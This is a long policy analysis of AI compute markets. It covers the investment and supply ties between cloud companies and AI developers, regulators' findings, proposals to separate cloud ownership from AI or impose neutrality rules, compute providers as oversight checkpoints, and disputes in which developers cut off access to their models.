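Anthropic buys computing from several companies that also finance it. Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Fortune reported that Google promised up to $40 billion the same month, with $30 billion of it dependent on milestones. Microsoft had committed up to $5 billion and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion in November 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

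These investors have little formal say. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its October filing for a stock-market listing, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. A company owned by Anthropic's founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board.

But a supplier can influence a customer without votes. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) reviewed the contracts attached to the filing. Google can tie its $30 billion to revenue targets, and Amazon's money depends partly on how much computing capacity arrives. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders can't judge how much pressure it is under to meet them.

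The contract with Broadcom, a chip company, also makes the supplier a lender. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and can pay the rent with up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. Broadcom therefore has a large stake in Anthropic's future income.

Another supplier, xAI's owner SpaceX, rents the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic. Your AI Reference (2026) gives the terms, citing a CNBC report on SpaceX's prospectus. The funding announcement on the website of GIC, an Anthropic investor, also lists new capacity from Amazon and from Google and Broadcom together.

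| Supplier and developer | Supplier's stake | Developer's purchases | Exclusivity or exit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 25% | $250 billion more of Azure services | OpenAI may also use Amazon's cloud | Microsoft; CentrumXP |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Capped at 12% | More than $100 billion over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts | Amazon is the primary provider, but not the only one | Rijo; Axios; GIC |
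| Google and Anthropic | About 14%, capped at 15% | 5 gigawatts of Google's chips, with Broadcom | Not exclusive | Fortune; GIC |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion invested | $30 billion of Azure services | Not exclusive | AllMind |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | None reported | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice | Your AI Reference |

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion of money on hand. As its suppliers know, Anthropic can meet these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing.

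### Chipmakers and developers' own data centres

Memory-chip makers have invested in developers too. Micron, Samsung and SK hynix joined Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. A chipmaker that owns a small share of one developer but sells to all of them has only a weak reason to favour that developer.

A developer can also own part of its chip supplier. AMD, which competes with Nvidia, announced in October 2025 that OpenAI could acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, as OpenAI installed AMD's chips and met other conditions. OpenAI might then want AMD to serve it first, as a customer that owns part of its supplier does in Höffler and Kranz's model.

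Some developers are trying to depend less on the big cloud companies. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. That November, Anthropic announced plans for $50 billion of data centres with Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company. These projects replace some of the old ties with new ones, because a developer still needs partners to finance, build and often run the sites.

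### What American officials found

In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition agency, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. The FTC's staff report on the results, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), leaves out confidential details, so readers often can't tell which company did what.

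The staff found that much of the investors' money came back to them. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud, according to press reports the staff cite, while Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic. One cloud company noted internally that it risked little by building data centres for its partner, because it could use the capacity itself or rent it to others if the partner failed.

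At least one contract also restricted how a developer could sell its own models. The developer had to keep the versions on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model through its own API first. This protected the cloud company's sales but made it harder for the developer to win customers by offering a better product.

The partnerships gave cloud companies information that an ordinary supplier wouldn't have. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends. Embedded employees were, according to one document, the main way of transferring knowledge about technology. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and one respondent warned that cloud companies might "clone" their partners' research. All three cloud companies also sell other developers' models to business customers, so they can see which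 models are popular before deciding what to build.

The report contains less evidence about developers outside the partnerships. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing. Another internal document contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, and that this was encouraging hoarding. This evidence shows that smaller developers could not get all the computing they needed, but not that a cloud company withheld chips from them to protect its partner.

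Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, drew a stronger conclusion than the staff, saying in a press release that the report showed how partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key inputs. The staff listed these possibilities as "areas to watch" and said they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law. Two commissioners partly dissented (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). President Trump made Ferguson chair three days later. In August, Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the report's significance under the new administration as uncertain.

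### What British officials found

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships under merger law and did not open an in-depth investigation into any of them. In September 2024 it decided that Anthropic's British business was too small for the Amazon deal to qualify for merger review. Two months later it concluded that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it accepted that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019, but found that Microsoft had not since gained control.

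All three decisions were about whether merger law applied. They don't establish that the partnerships were harmless, and the companies have since signed much larger contracts.

The CMA studied the effects on competition more directly in a separate inquiry into the cloud market, which ran from October 2023 to July 2025. Microsoft and Amazon together had as much as 70% of British customers' spending, according to National Technology's *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. The inquiry group found technical and commercial barriers to switching cloud providers, and found that Microsoft's software licences made it harder for Amazon and Google to compete in cloud services. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance* reported that the group thought AI's effect on cloud competition was limited so far but likely to grow.

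The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended considering whether to give Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose binding rules on how they price, license and connect their services. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to investigate the two companies' cloud services, which the law firm Macfarlanes called a surprise. The board instead accepted non-binding commitments from both on interoperability and on the fees customers pay to move data out, according to Tech Policy Press.

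In May, the CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software. *CMA opens Microsoft SMS probe over cloud & AI power* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the CMA will consider whether bundling and licensing hold back new AI companies as well as rival clouds. Any harm it found would come from Microsoft's power in office software, which would not shrink if Microsoft sold its OpenAI shares.

### Documented harm and feared harm

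The best-documented harm is therefore to other cloud companies and their customers. The chip shortage hurt small developers in 2023, when some waited months for capacity, but a shortage would have hurt somebody regardless of who owned the cloud companies. The transfer of sensitive information is also well documented, though the FTC staff did not trace a particular lost sale or copied product to it. Neither authority has reported a case in which a cloud company withheld or degraded computing power to help its own models or a developer it partly owned.

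That absence is only moderately reassuring. Most contracts are confidential, and a developer may not know that a competitor received its chips a month earlier. Developers also have reasons to keep quiet. PitchBook (2026) described Amazon and Google as Anthropic's largest investors and its largest commercial counterparties, so Anthropic could lose both funding and sales if it quarreled publicly with either.

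There is also good evidence against foreclosure. Anthropic has bought capacity from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, all of which develop models that compete with Claude, and it sells Claude on the three largest clouds. Microsoft trains its own models, yet its cloud offered more than 11,000 models in 2025, including some from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, according to Microsoft's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). These companies probably wouldn't sign such contracts if they mainly wanted to shut out competitors.

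SpaceX has the clearest reason not to discriminate against a competitor. Anthropic pays it $15 billion a year, which it would lose if it cut Anthropic off to help xAI, unless another customer rented the data centre. In a shortage, when every chip has a waiting customer, a supplier can refuse a competitor and earn the same margin from someone else. In the discrimination test, the cost of losing the competitor's business, *m*, then falls towards zero, even for a supplier with very large contracts.

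How quickly a customer can leave also matters. The FTC staff found signs that OpenAI was still moving its software to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the two companies' first agreement. Software written for one kind of chip may need rewriting for another. Anthropic already uses several kinds, so it might cope better with 90 days' notice from SpaceX than OpenAI would have coped with such notice in 2019. A small developer with one supplier might not cope. The contrary evidence comes mainly from the largest and best-funded customers, so it can't show how clouds treat other customers.

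### Compute providers as a checkpoint

Some AI safety proposals would use compute providers as a source of information for governments. Training a frontier model uses a very large number of advanced chips for weeks or months. Few companies can supply that many, and each knows, without reading the customer's data, who is paying, how many chips they are using and for how long.

The simplest proposal copies the "know your customer" rules for banks. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who rent computing power above a threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. A related paper, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), added that providers could check customers' claims about their training runs and, in some cases, cut off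 customers who broke the rules.

The United States has tried parts of this approach. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

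A provider could estimate whether a customer was near such a threshold. Suppose the customer uses 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieving 40% of that in practice. Together they perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and would reach 10²⁶ in about 58 days. The provider knows the number of chips and days from its bills, but it may not know whether the customer was training one large model, training several small ones or answering users' questions, so its estimate is an upper limit.

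The estimate also fails if a developer divides the work between providers. If two clouds each supplied half of the computing for a run of 10²⁶ operations, both would see a customer below the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI now buy from several suppliers, which protects them from foreclosure but makes them harder to monitor, because a government would have to combine the suppliers' reports. A developer that trains in its own data centre, as Google does, has no outside provider and would have to report the run itself.

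Verifying a limit on training requires more than bills. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would check that the snapshots matched it. They would also need to track where advanced chips went, to make sure a developer wasn't using undeclared ones.

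Such checks would matter if developers agreed to slow down together. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company even if other developers don't, but thinks the rest of its plan for pacing AI development has to apply across the industry. Under an industry-wide plan, each company would want evidence that the others were complying, and compute providers could supply some of it.

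### Would a provider report its own customer?

A stake gives the provider a reason to stay silent. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, which makes a 25% share worth about $213 billion. If a government halt to a training run lowered OpenAI's value by, say, 5%, Microsoft would lose more than $10 billion on paper, about as much as it earns from OpenAI in a quarter. Amazon's results already move with the value of its customer Anthropic. Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

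A provider that sold its shares in a developer would no longer lose investment value by suspending that developer, but it could still lose revenue. Broadcom's notes create a similar problem, because a lender also suffers if the borrower stops growing. Providers have less reason to avoid suspending a customer when chips are scarce, since they can rent the capacity to someone else. An investor might even act sooner than an ordinary supplier if it feared that a disaster would destroy its investment, and it often knows more about what the developer is doing.

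A provider with a competing model may have the opposite bias. If the law let SpaceX suspend customers on suspicion of dangerous training, SpaceX could suspend Anthropic, which would help xAI. Even if providers couldn't suspend customers, their reports would contain commercially valuable facts. One cloud company in the FTC study described its partnership as a kind of crystal ball for future infrastructure needs. A reporting rule would therefore need information barriers inside the provider.

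These conflicts are easier to manage when a provider reports which chips a customer used and when than when it judges whether that customer is dangerous. A regulator can check the report against invoices, electricity use and chip sales records, and fine a provider that leaves something out. It can't check a provider's opinion of its largest customer's safety in the same way, so the decision to suspend a training run would be safer with someone who has no financial stake in it.

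## What would legal or ownership separation of compute gain and cost?

The most detailed plan for separating cloud computing from AI is the sample bill for Congress in *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025). Starting 12 months after enactment, it would bar any company that rents out computing from owning, controlling or having a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or software sold as an online service. The two companies could not share directors or staff. A cloud company could still use AI to run its own operations.

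The ban also applies to whoever owns the cloud company. Amazon's online store and Google's search engine both use AI models, so each parent would in practice have to give up its whole cloud business. Control starts at 25% of the shares, profits, assets or board seats. "Beneficial interest" depends on access to competitively sensitive information or influence over strategy, and its definition doesn't mention shares. Amazon's non-voting stake in Anthropic would therefore count if it came with inside information. Read literally, the definition would also cover an ordinary supply contract that let a cloud company see when a developer planned its next training run. It would not cover a small shareholder with no information and no influence.

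The bill exempts private clouds, which are computing that a company owns for its own use, so Meta could keep training models in its own data centres. Ramzanali accepts that this leaves some vertical integration, but thinks the exemption makes the law easier to administer.

A separate part of the bill sets neutrality rules. Cloud companies would have to give similarly situated customers equal access, prices and quality, and publish their prices. They could not give affiliates priority for scarce chips. The bill would also ban volume discounts, free credits for start-ups and charges for moving data out. Ramzanali thinks separation and neutrality would work best together but could each work alone.

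*Engineering the Cloud Commons*, by the American anti-monopoly group the Open Markets Institute, treats the cloud as a utility. The institute wants a dedicated regulator, like those for electricity, telecoms and railways, and a forced sale of the largest companies' cloud businesses. Its submission to the European Union, *Cloud & AI Development Act*, asks for Amazon, Google and Microsoft to divest "the bulk of their cloud operations". The institute hopes this would also resolve Europe's worries about depending on American companies, but an independent Amazon cloud would still be American, and the US government could give it the same orders. Von Thun and Colville, in *Taming the Hyperscalers*, would accept functional separation as an alternative.

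One option the AI Now Institute lists is to prevent big technology companies from owning energy companies and data centres. That could end the private clouds that Ramzanali exempts.

### The case for narrower remedies

Zach Meyers and Marc Bourreau make the fullest case against early intervention, in two papers for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members are regulators and companies. Amazon, Microsoft, and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators supported the main paper. *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?* (Meyers and Bourreau, 2025) observes that officials have mostly identified problems that might develop, rather than conduct that has already happened. Meyers and Bourreau would leave vertical integration to ordinary competition law, which lets officials weigh the effects of each practice.

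Meyers and Bourreau mainly argue that a company can help customers by favouring its own service. It may need to build AI into its existing products to win enough users to justify a risky investment. If customers have good alternatives, a rival can lose business without competition weakening. They also say partnerships give developers money and computing power, and would examine exclusivity clauses closely instead of banning the deals. They concede that authorities acted too late in older digital markets, but think AI is less likely to end up with a single winner.

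Other critics of the cloud market also prefer targeted measures. ECIPE (2025), a European trade-policy think tank, recommends faster technical standards, guidance on licensing, and government contracts that require systems to work on several clouds. Manganelli's *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* looks for a neutrality rule within the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that regulates the conduct of the largest digital companies, or "gatekeepers". Tech Policy Press's *What the EU Needs to Do to Challenge Big Tech Cloud Dominance* prioritizes measures that the EU could clearly achieve soon.

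The EU is moving in this direction. In June 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. Neither met the act's numerical thresholds, but the Commission found that they were the two largest clouds in the EU, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, reported that a decision was in draft, and in December Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, still described it as forthcoming. The designation may do little about AI because, as Meyers and Bourreau point out, the act's duty to give non-discriminatory access doesn't extend to cloud services.

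Conduct rules also have drawbacks. A ban on free credits would take cheap computing away from small developers. From 12 January 2027 another EU law, the Data Act, will ban charges for switching cloud providers, and Meyers and Bourreau cite research suggesting that providers may recover the money by raising prices for storage or computing. They also cite a model by Mantovani and colleagues in which customers gained from such a ban if switching was otherwise fairly easy, but the dominant provider lost more than customers gained.

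### How compute differs from older networks

Open Future's *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty* (2026) contrasts the cloud with energy and telecoms, where EU law requires companies to separate services from infrastructure and give outsiders access to that infrastructure. The table shows how far the comparison holds.

| | Electricity grid | Local telephone lines | Railway track | Computing for AI |
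|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a natural monopoly? | Yes | Yes, until cable, mobile and fibre arrived | Usually | No, but entry is very expensive |
| Is the boundary stable? | Yes | Around wires, but not around services | Mostly | Around data centres, but not around services |
| How much coordination does it need? | Constant, but one power station can replace another | Little for calls, more for new services | A great deal, often within minutes | Little for standard chips, more for chips designed with a model |
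| How fast does technology change? | Slowly | Slowly at first, then fast | Slowly | Very fast |
| Who funds investment? | Customers, through regulated charges | Companies under price controls, sometimes with subsidies | Often the state | Shareholders and lenders, with no regulated return |

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Ramzanali puts the three largest cloud companies' combined share at two-thirds, while CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* puts it at about 75% of the public cloud and almost all its new AI projects. But developers can also rent from specialists such as CoreWeave, install their own chips in a shared data centre, or build their own data centre. CERRE expects smaller clouds to gain as spending shifts from training models to answering users' questions, because many of them could never afford training equipment.

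Compute is therefore an oligopoly, a market with a few powerful suppliers. A forced sale would turn three integrated oligopolists into three independent ones with the same market shares. They would have less reason to favour particular developers, but could still overcharge all of them.

The boundary would be hard to draw. Ramzanali groups raw computing with the tools for building and running software on it because he thinks nobody could separate them today. He relies on the American standards agency's 2011 definitions and would have the agency describe the common product categories. Amazon's cloud alone listed 356 products in May 2025. One of them, Bedrock, lets customers use models from Anthropic and other developers. The bill bans any business that makes an AI model available, so an independent Amazon cloud might have to drop Bedrock even if it owned no models. American regulators had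 similar trouble drawing a boundary for voice mail.

Meyers and Bourreau note that telecoms regulators generally imposed switching rules on services that were already fairly standard, which AI computing isn't. Commercial ties also change quickly. Ramzanali found that in August 2025, the main models of each of the three leading developers were built into the menus of only those clouds that had a financial stake in that developer. Since then, Claude has become available on all three of the largest clouds, although Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic. OpenAI has won the right to work with Amazon's cloud.

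CERRE puts cloud companies' AI investment at about $250 billion in 2025. A grid owner can usually recover approved spending from its customers even if demand is lower than expected, but a cloud company takes the loss itself. A rule that reduced its expected profit could therefore discourage construction more than the same rule would in electricity.

### The discrimination test with AI figures

How much a cloud owner gains from harming a rival developer depends largely on whether the rival can leave the cloud. Suppose the cloud earns 30 cents on each dollar of computing, the midpoint of the 20% to 40% range that the Open Markets Institute takes from Ofcom. The other figures are invented. Each subscription needs a dollar of computing and earns its developer 70 cents after the developer pays the cloud's normal price. If 35% of the subscribers a rival loses move to the owner's developer, that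 developer gains about 25 cents for each subscription the rival loses.

The table shows what the cloud loses in return, after counting the extra computing that the owner's developer buys. The last column gives the minimum weight *w* that managers would have to put on the developer's profit for discrimination to be worthwhile.

| Situation | Cloud's loss per subscription | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
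| Spare capacity; the rival moves five dollars of computing elsewhere for each subscription it loses | $1.40 | 5.7 |
| Spare capacity; the rival can't move | $0.20 | 0.8 |
| Chip shortage; the rival can't move, and other customers take its chips | $0.02 | 0.08 |

If a rival developer can move to another cloud, even a fully integrated company (*w* = 1) loses by discriminating against it. If the rival can't move, Google would gain by favouring Gemini, but Amazon would not gain by favouring Anthropic, because it may own no more than 12% of the developer. In a compute shortage, both would gain, because the rival would find it harder to leave and the cloud could more easily replace it as a customer.

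Google also owns about 14% of Anthropic, so it would lose about another 10 cents for each subscription Anthropic lost. If Google had spare capacity and Anthropic couldn't move to another provider, Google's total loss would rise to about 30 cents, more than the 25 cents Gemini would gain. Making Google sell its Anthropic shares but letting it keep Gemini could therefore give it a reason to mistreat Anthropic that it doesn't have now. In a shortage, the shares would not be enough to protect Anthropic.

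Better evidence could change all of these results. The 20% to 40% margin is for cloud services in general, and the margin on AI computing may be higher or lower. Outsiders don't know where a developer's lost customers go, how long each developer would need to move its work, or who is waiting for chips. According to the Open Markets Institute, a European Commission workshop in June 2025 revealed that nobody knew how much cloud capacity Europe had. The institute proposes requiring providers to publish their capacity and how much of it customers are using. That would cost far less than a divestiture and would help a regulator tell a shortage from favouritism.

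Ramzanali reads the FTC staff's report as showing that one large cloud company gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips so that it could serve a major AI partner. That would fit the shortage case. But a supplier may put its biggest customer first even if it has no stake in that customer, so the incident doesn't show that ownership was the cause.

### What each degree of separation would cost

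Google can design chips for the models it expects to train, and its model builders can plan for chips that don't exist yet. Separate accounts would not interfere with this, but functional separation would, because rival developers would object if Gemini's engineers could brief the chip designers and their own engineers could not. Google would have to end those conversations or open them to every large customer. Much of the benefit of this coordination might therefore be lost before any change of ownership, as Mulder and colleagues expected in Dutch electricity. Ramzanali doesn't estimate the size of the loss.

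Some joint design already happens between separate companies. Microsoft developed its Maia 100 chip in partnership with OpenAI, and Anthropic uses chips that Amazon designed. But Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic, so these examples don't show how well companies without such ties would cooperate.

Data centres might also become more expensive to finance. Google can pay for them partly from advertising profits, while an independent cloud company would have to borrow against its own income. Dutch electricity companies paid about 0.15 percentage points more interest after separation, which would be $150 million a year on $100 billion of debt. Lenders might charge a cloud company more than that because it has no regulated income, and each full percentage point would cost $1 billion a year. Under legal separation, the parent could guarantee its subsidiary's debts and avoid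 most of the extra interest, though rivals might call the guarantee a subsidy.

Ramzanali expects separation to raise the companies' value instead. Investors often value a conglomerate at less than its parts would be worth separately, and an independent cloud might attract customers who dislike buying from a competitor. He notes that Amazon's cloud earned about 60% of the company's operating income in 2025, so it could probably borrow on good terms. Separation might hurt developers more, because some depend on cloud companies for investment as well as computing.

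Existing contracts would take time to unwind. An agreement to buy computing can survive a sale of shares, but the parties would have to renegotiate if the investment had influenced the price. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models, which runs until 2032, might also conflict with a ban on cloud companies using AI. Ramzanali's bill allows 12 months for all of this, while AT&T had about two years between its settlement and its break-up. The three largest cloud companies would also have to reorganise at the same time. They would probably give shares in the new companies to their own shareholders, as New Zealand's Telecom did, because few buyers could afford a business that large.

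Separation would also change who holds a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which let anyone who copies them run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep weights on other companies' machines, so cloud companies could sell their shares in these two developers without creating a new risk. Gemini's weights can stay inside Google. If Google sold its cloud and Gemini kept using it, Google would need encryption, inspection rights and limits on the cloud staff's access. Functional or legal separation would add less risk, since the weights would stay in the same group. A cloud company with no model of its own would have less reason to misuse a customer's weights, but outsiders would have just as much reason to steal them.

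### Google and Amazon compared

Separate accounts would cost Google little and would show what its cloud charges Gemini for computing, which rivals could compare with what they pay. Functional separation could add published rules for the order in which customers get chips, and bonuses based on the cloud's results. Legal separation would require the cloud to have independent managers and formal contracts with Gemini, but without a price regulator the cloud could still overcharge every developer.

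An independent operator could allocate capacity itself. But it would have to decide which company's training run should go first, and Google would have less reason to build data centres it could not control.

Full ownership separation might leave Google more integrated than supporters of separation intend. Under Ramzanali's exemption for private clouds, Google could sell its cloud rental business but keep its chip designers and the data centres that train Gemini. Anthropic, which rents Google's chips, might then depend on a company that no longer designed them. If leasing a whole data centre counts as cloud computing, which the bill leaves unclear, SpaceX could have to either sell xAI or stop renting to Anthropic and give up $15 billion a year. If it kept xAI, Anthropic would lose a data centre because of a law meant to protect developers from their suppliers.

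Amazon's tie to Anthropic is easier to cut. A barrier between the staff who handle the investment and those who sell computing to Anthropic's competitors would be more useful than separate accounts, which would achieve little because Anthropic is already a separate company with its own managers. Amazon could also put its cloud business in a subsidiary with independent directors and keep the Anthropic shares in the parent company.

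Forcing Amazon to sell its shares in Anthropic would end its claim on Anthropic's profits without breaking up a data centre or a design team. The sale would be simpler once Anthropic's shares trade on a stock exchange. But Anthropic would lose an investor, and Amazon would still have its own models to favour.

### Would separation make AI safer?

A cloud company that sold its shares in a developer would have less reason to stay silent about that developer's conduct, but the sale would not require it to report that conduct. Ramzanali's bill would make the Commerce Department finish its 2024 rule on identifying foreign customers, but without the section on large training runs. He cites civil society groups that thought this section didn't address a proven risk and would be hard to administer. The remaining identity checks would not apply to American developers.

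The neutrality rules could discourage a provider from acting on safety concerns. They have no exception for safety, and the bill lets injured customers sue for three times their losses. A cloud company that suspended a training run might have to convince a court that the developer was not "similarly situated" to its other customers.

Fairer access to chips could also help more developers reach the frontier, which would put each of them under more pressure to release models quickly. Ramzanali argues that an inefficient cloud market weakens American leadership in AI, so he would count faster progress as a benefit, but anyone who thinks AI is already advancing faster than developers can make it safe would count it as a harm. The Open Markets Institute argues that the largest companies favour AI that needs enormous amounts of computing because they control the supply, which suggests that breaking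 them up might encourage smaller models. But an independent cloud would make its money by selling computing, so it would have at least as much reason to want customers to train large models.

Separation might instead lead cloud companies to build less. In Cremer and De Donder's model, a network owner builds less when it has no stake in its customers. If cloud companies behaved the same way, a shortage of chips could hold back training for a while. Developers would then have more reason to build and run their own data centres, where no outside provider could report on them.

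## Should developers be barred from selling products built on their own models?

Many companies that sell AI products don't train models. Makers of coding assistants and legal research tools usually rely on a developer's API, so a developer that sells a similar product is both their supplier and their competitor.

Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, received 88% of what businesses spent on model APIs in 2025. All three also sell coding assistants. A developer can also have a stake in one of its customers. OpenAI's start-up fund invested in Harvey, a legal AI company that uses OpenAI's models, which gives OpenAI a reason to favour Harvey over other legal start-ups.

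### Customers who lost access

In spring 2025 OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Windsurf's coding assistant relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. Weeks after the press reported a deal, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3 models. Windsurf also hadn't received direct access to the newer Claude 4 models when they launched, although The American Bazaar reported that its competitors Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it.

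Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf's paying users regained direct access within weeks, and OpenAI never completed the purchase.

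Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, Devin and Copilot even though they also competed with Claude Code, which supports Kaplan's explanation. This also means Anthropic would have had the same motive if it had never sold a coding assistant, because OpenAI's models compete with its own.

Anthropic later cut off other developers directly. It revoked OpenAI's access in August 2025, after OpenAI used Claude to benchmark its models and test safety responses. In January 2026 it blocked staff at xAI, who were reaching Claude through Cursor. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* points to a clause in Anthropic's commercial terms that bars customers from using Claude to build a competing product. Anthropic's *K12 terms*, for schools, contain the same ban. Read literally, the clause would forbid any coding assistant built on Claude. Anthropic clearly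 doesn't enforce it that way, but start-ups have no assurance that this will continue.

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor ended differently, with OpenAI setting a cut-off date of 12 November and withholding its next model, Astra. When OpenAI gave notice in August 2026, it said that Twitter had broken a contract after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The violation was distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. IDC (2026), a market research firm, called distillation a first-order competitive risk for technology suppliers.

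When the cutoff date came, OpenAI extended it. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models, now including Astra, in the product, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the deal includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. If those protections work, a contract has dealt with a problem that OpenAI had thought serious enough to justify cutting off access.

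Cursor was also well placed to bargain. According to 鲍's *OpenAI断供Cursor引爆编程AI洗牌*, OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Anthropic promised more computing power to run Claude on Cursor. It was willing to supply a company owned by a competing developer, though it had found that idea odd in Windsurf's case. But Cursor's owner, SpaceX, also rents Anthropic a data centre, and an ordinary start-up has nothing comparable to offer.

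### When the price changes

A developer can also disadvantage an outside product through pricing. Anthropic sells Claude subscriptions for a flat monthly fee of up to $200, which covers use of Claude Code within certain limits. Some subscribers had also been using their subscriptions to run Claude in other companies' tools. One of these, OpenCode, imitated Claude Code to make this work, until Anthropic blocked it in January 2026.

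On 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans in outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, which can run Claude around the clock. They could still use Claude in those tools if they paid by usage, which The Next Web (2026) said would raise some people's costs by up to 50 times. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). He added that Anthropic was prioritizing customers who used its own products and API.

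A programmer quoted by VentureBeat estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices. An independent company that paid those prices and charged $200 for its own assistant would lose more than $800 on such a customer. Economists call this a margin squeeze, in which a competitor that has to buy an input from a supplier can't profitably match that supplier's retail price.

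A single heavy user doesn't prove a squeeze, though, because a flat price depends on average use. Suppose one subscriber in ten uses $1,000 of computing at API prices and the other nine use $50 each. At $200 each, the ten pay $2,000 and use $1,450, so an independent assistant with the same customers could match the price. If three of its ten customers were heavy users, the ten would use $3,350 and it would lose money. Tools that run all night probably attract more heavy users. OpenCode responded to the block with its own $200 plan, reportedly using a business API, so it evidently thought it could match Anthropic's price. A regulator would need usage data from both companies to determine whether there was a squeeze.

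### What the neutrality proposal would require

Existing law does little for a customer in Windsurf's position. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) notes that European switching rules protect customers who leave a cloud provider, but not those it drops.

Ramzanali and Rajan attach a draft law to their proposal that developers treat similarly situated customers alike. It covers anyone who offers a foundation model across state or national borders, and any parent company that controls such a business, with no minimum size. The draft defines a foundation model so broadly that a simple spam filter might count.

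The general rule against unreasonable discrimination covers reliability, usage limits and access to new versions as well as price and speed. It also applies if the favoured customer is a company the developer has merely invested in. Developers could still charge more for faster service if the tiers didn't discriminate unreasonably.

The draft would also bar a developer from charging customers for switching to another model or using several at once, and from using confidential business information from a customer's application to compete with that application. The developer would have to publish its prices, its rules for refusing service and its policies on service quality.

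The draft would also bar a developer from favouring its own businesses or partners when it allocates scarce computing power. This ban is stricter than the general rule because it has no reasonableness test. Anthropic gave limited capacity as a reason in both the Windsurf and the subscription disputes, but under the draft that would not justify serving Claude Code's users ahead of a competitor's.

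The draft also prohibits bundling access to a model with a product that isn't needed to provide the model. Claude Code isn't needed to provide Claude, so a court that read the rule literally might find that Anthropic could not sell the two together. The neutrality rule would then come close to banning applications. Ramzanali and Rajan can't have intended this, since they assume elsewhere in the draft that developers own applications.

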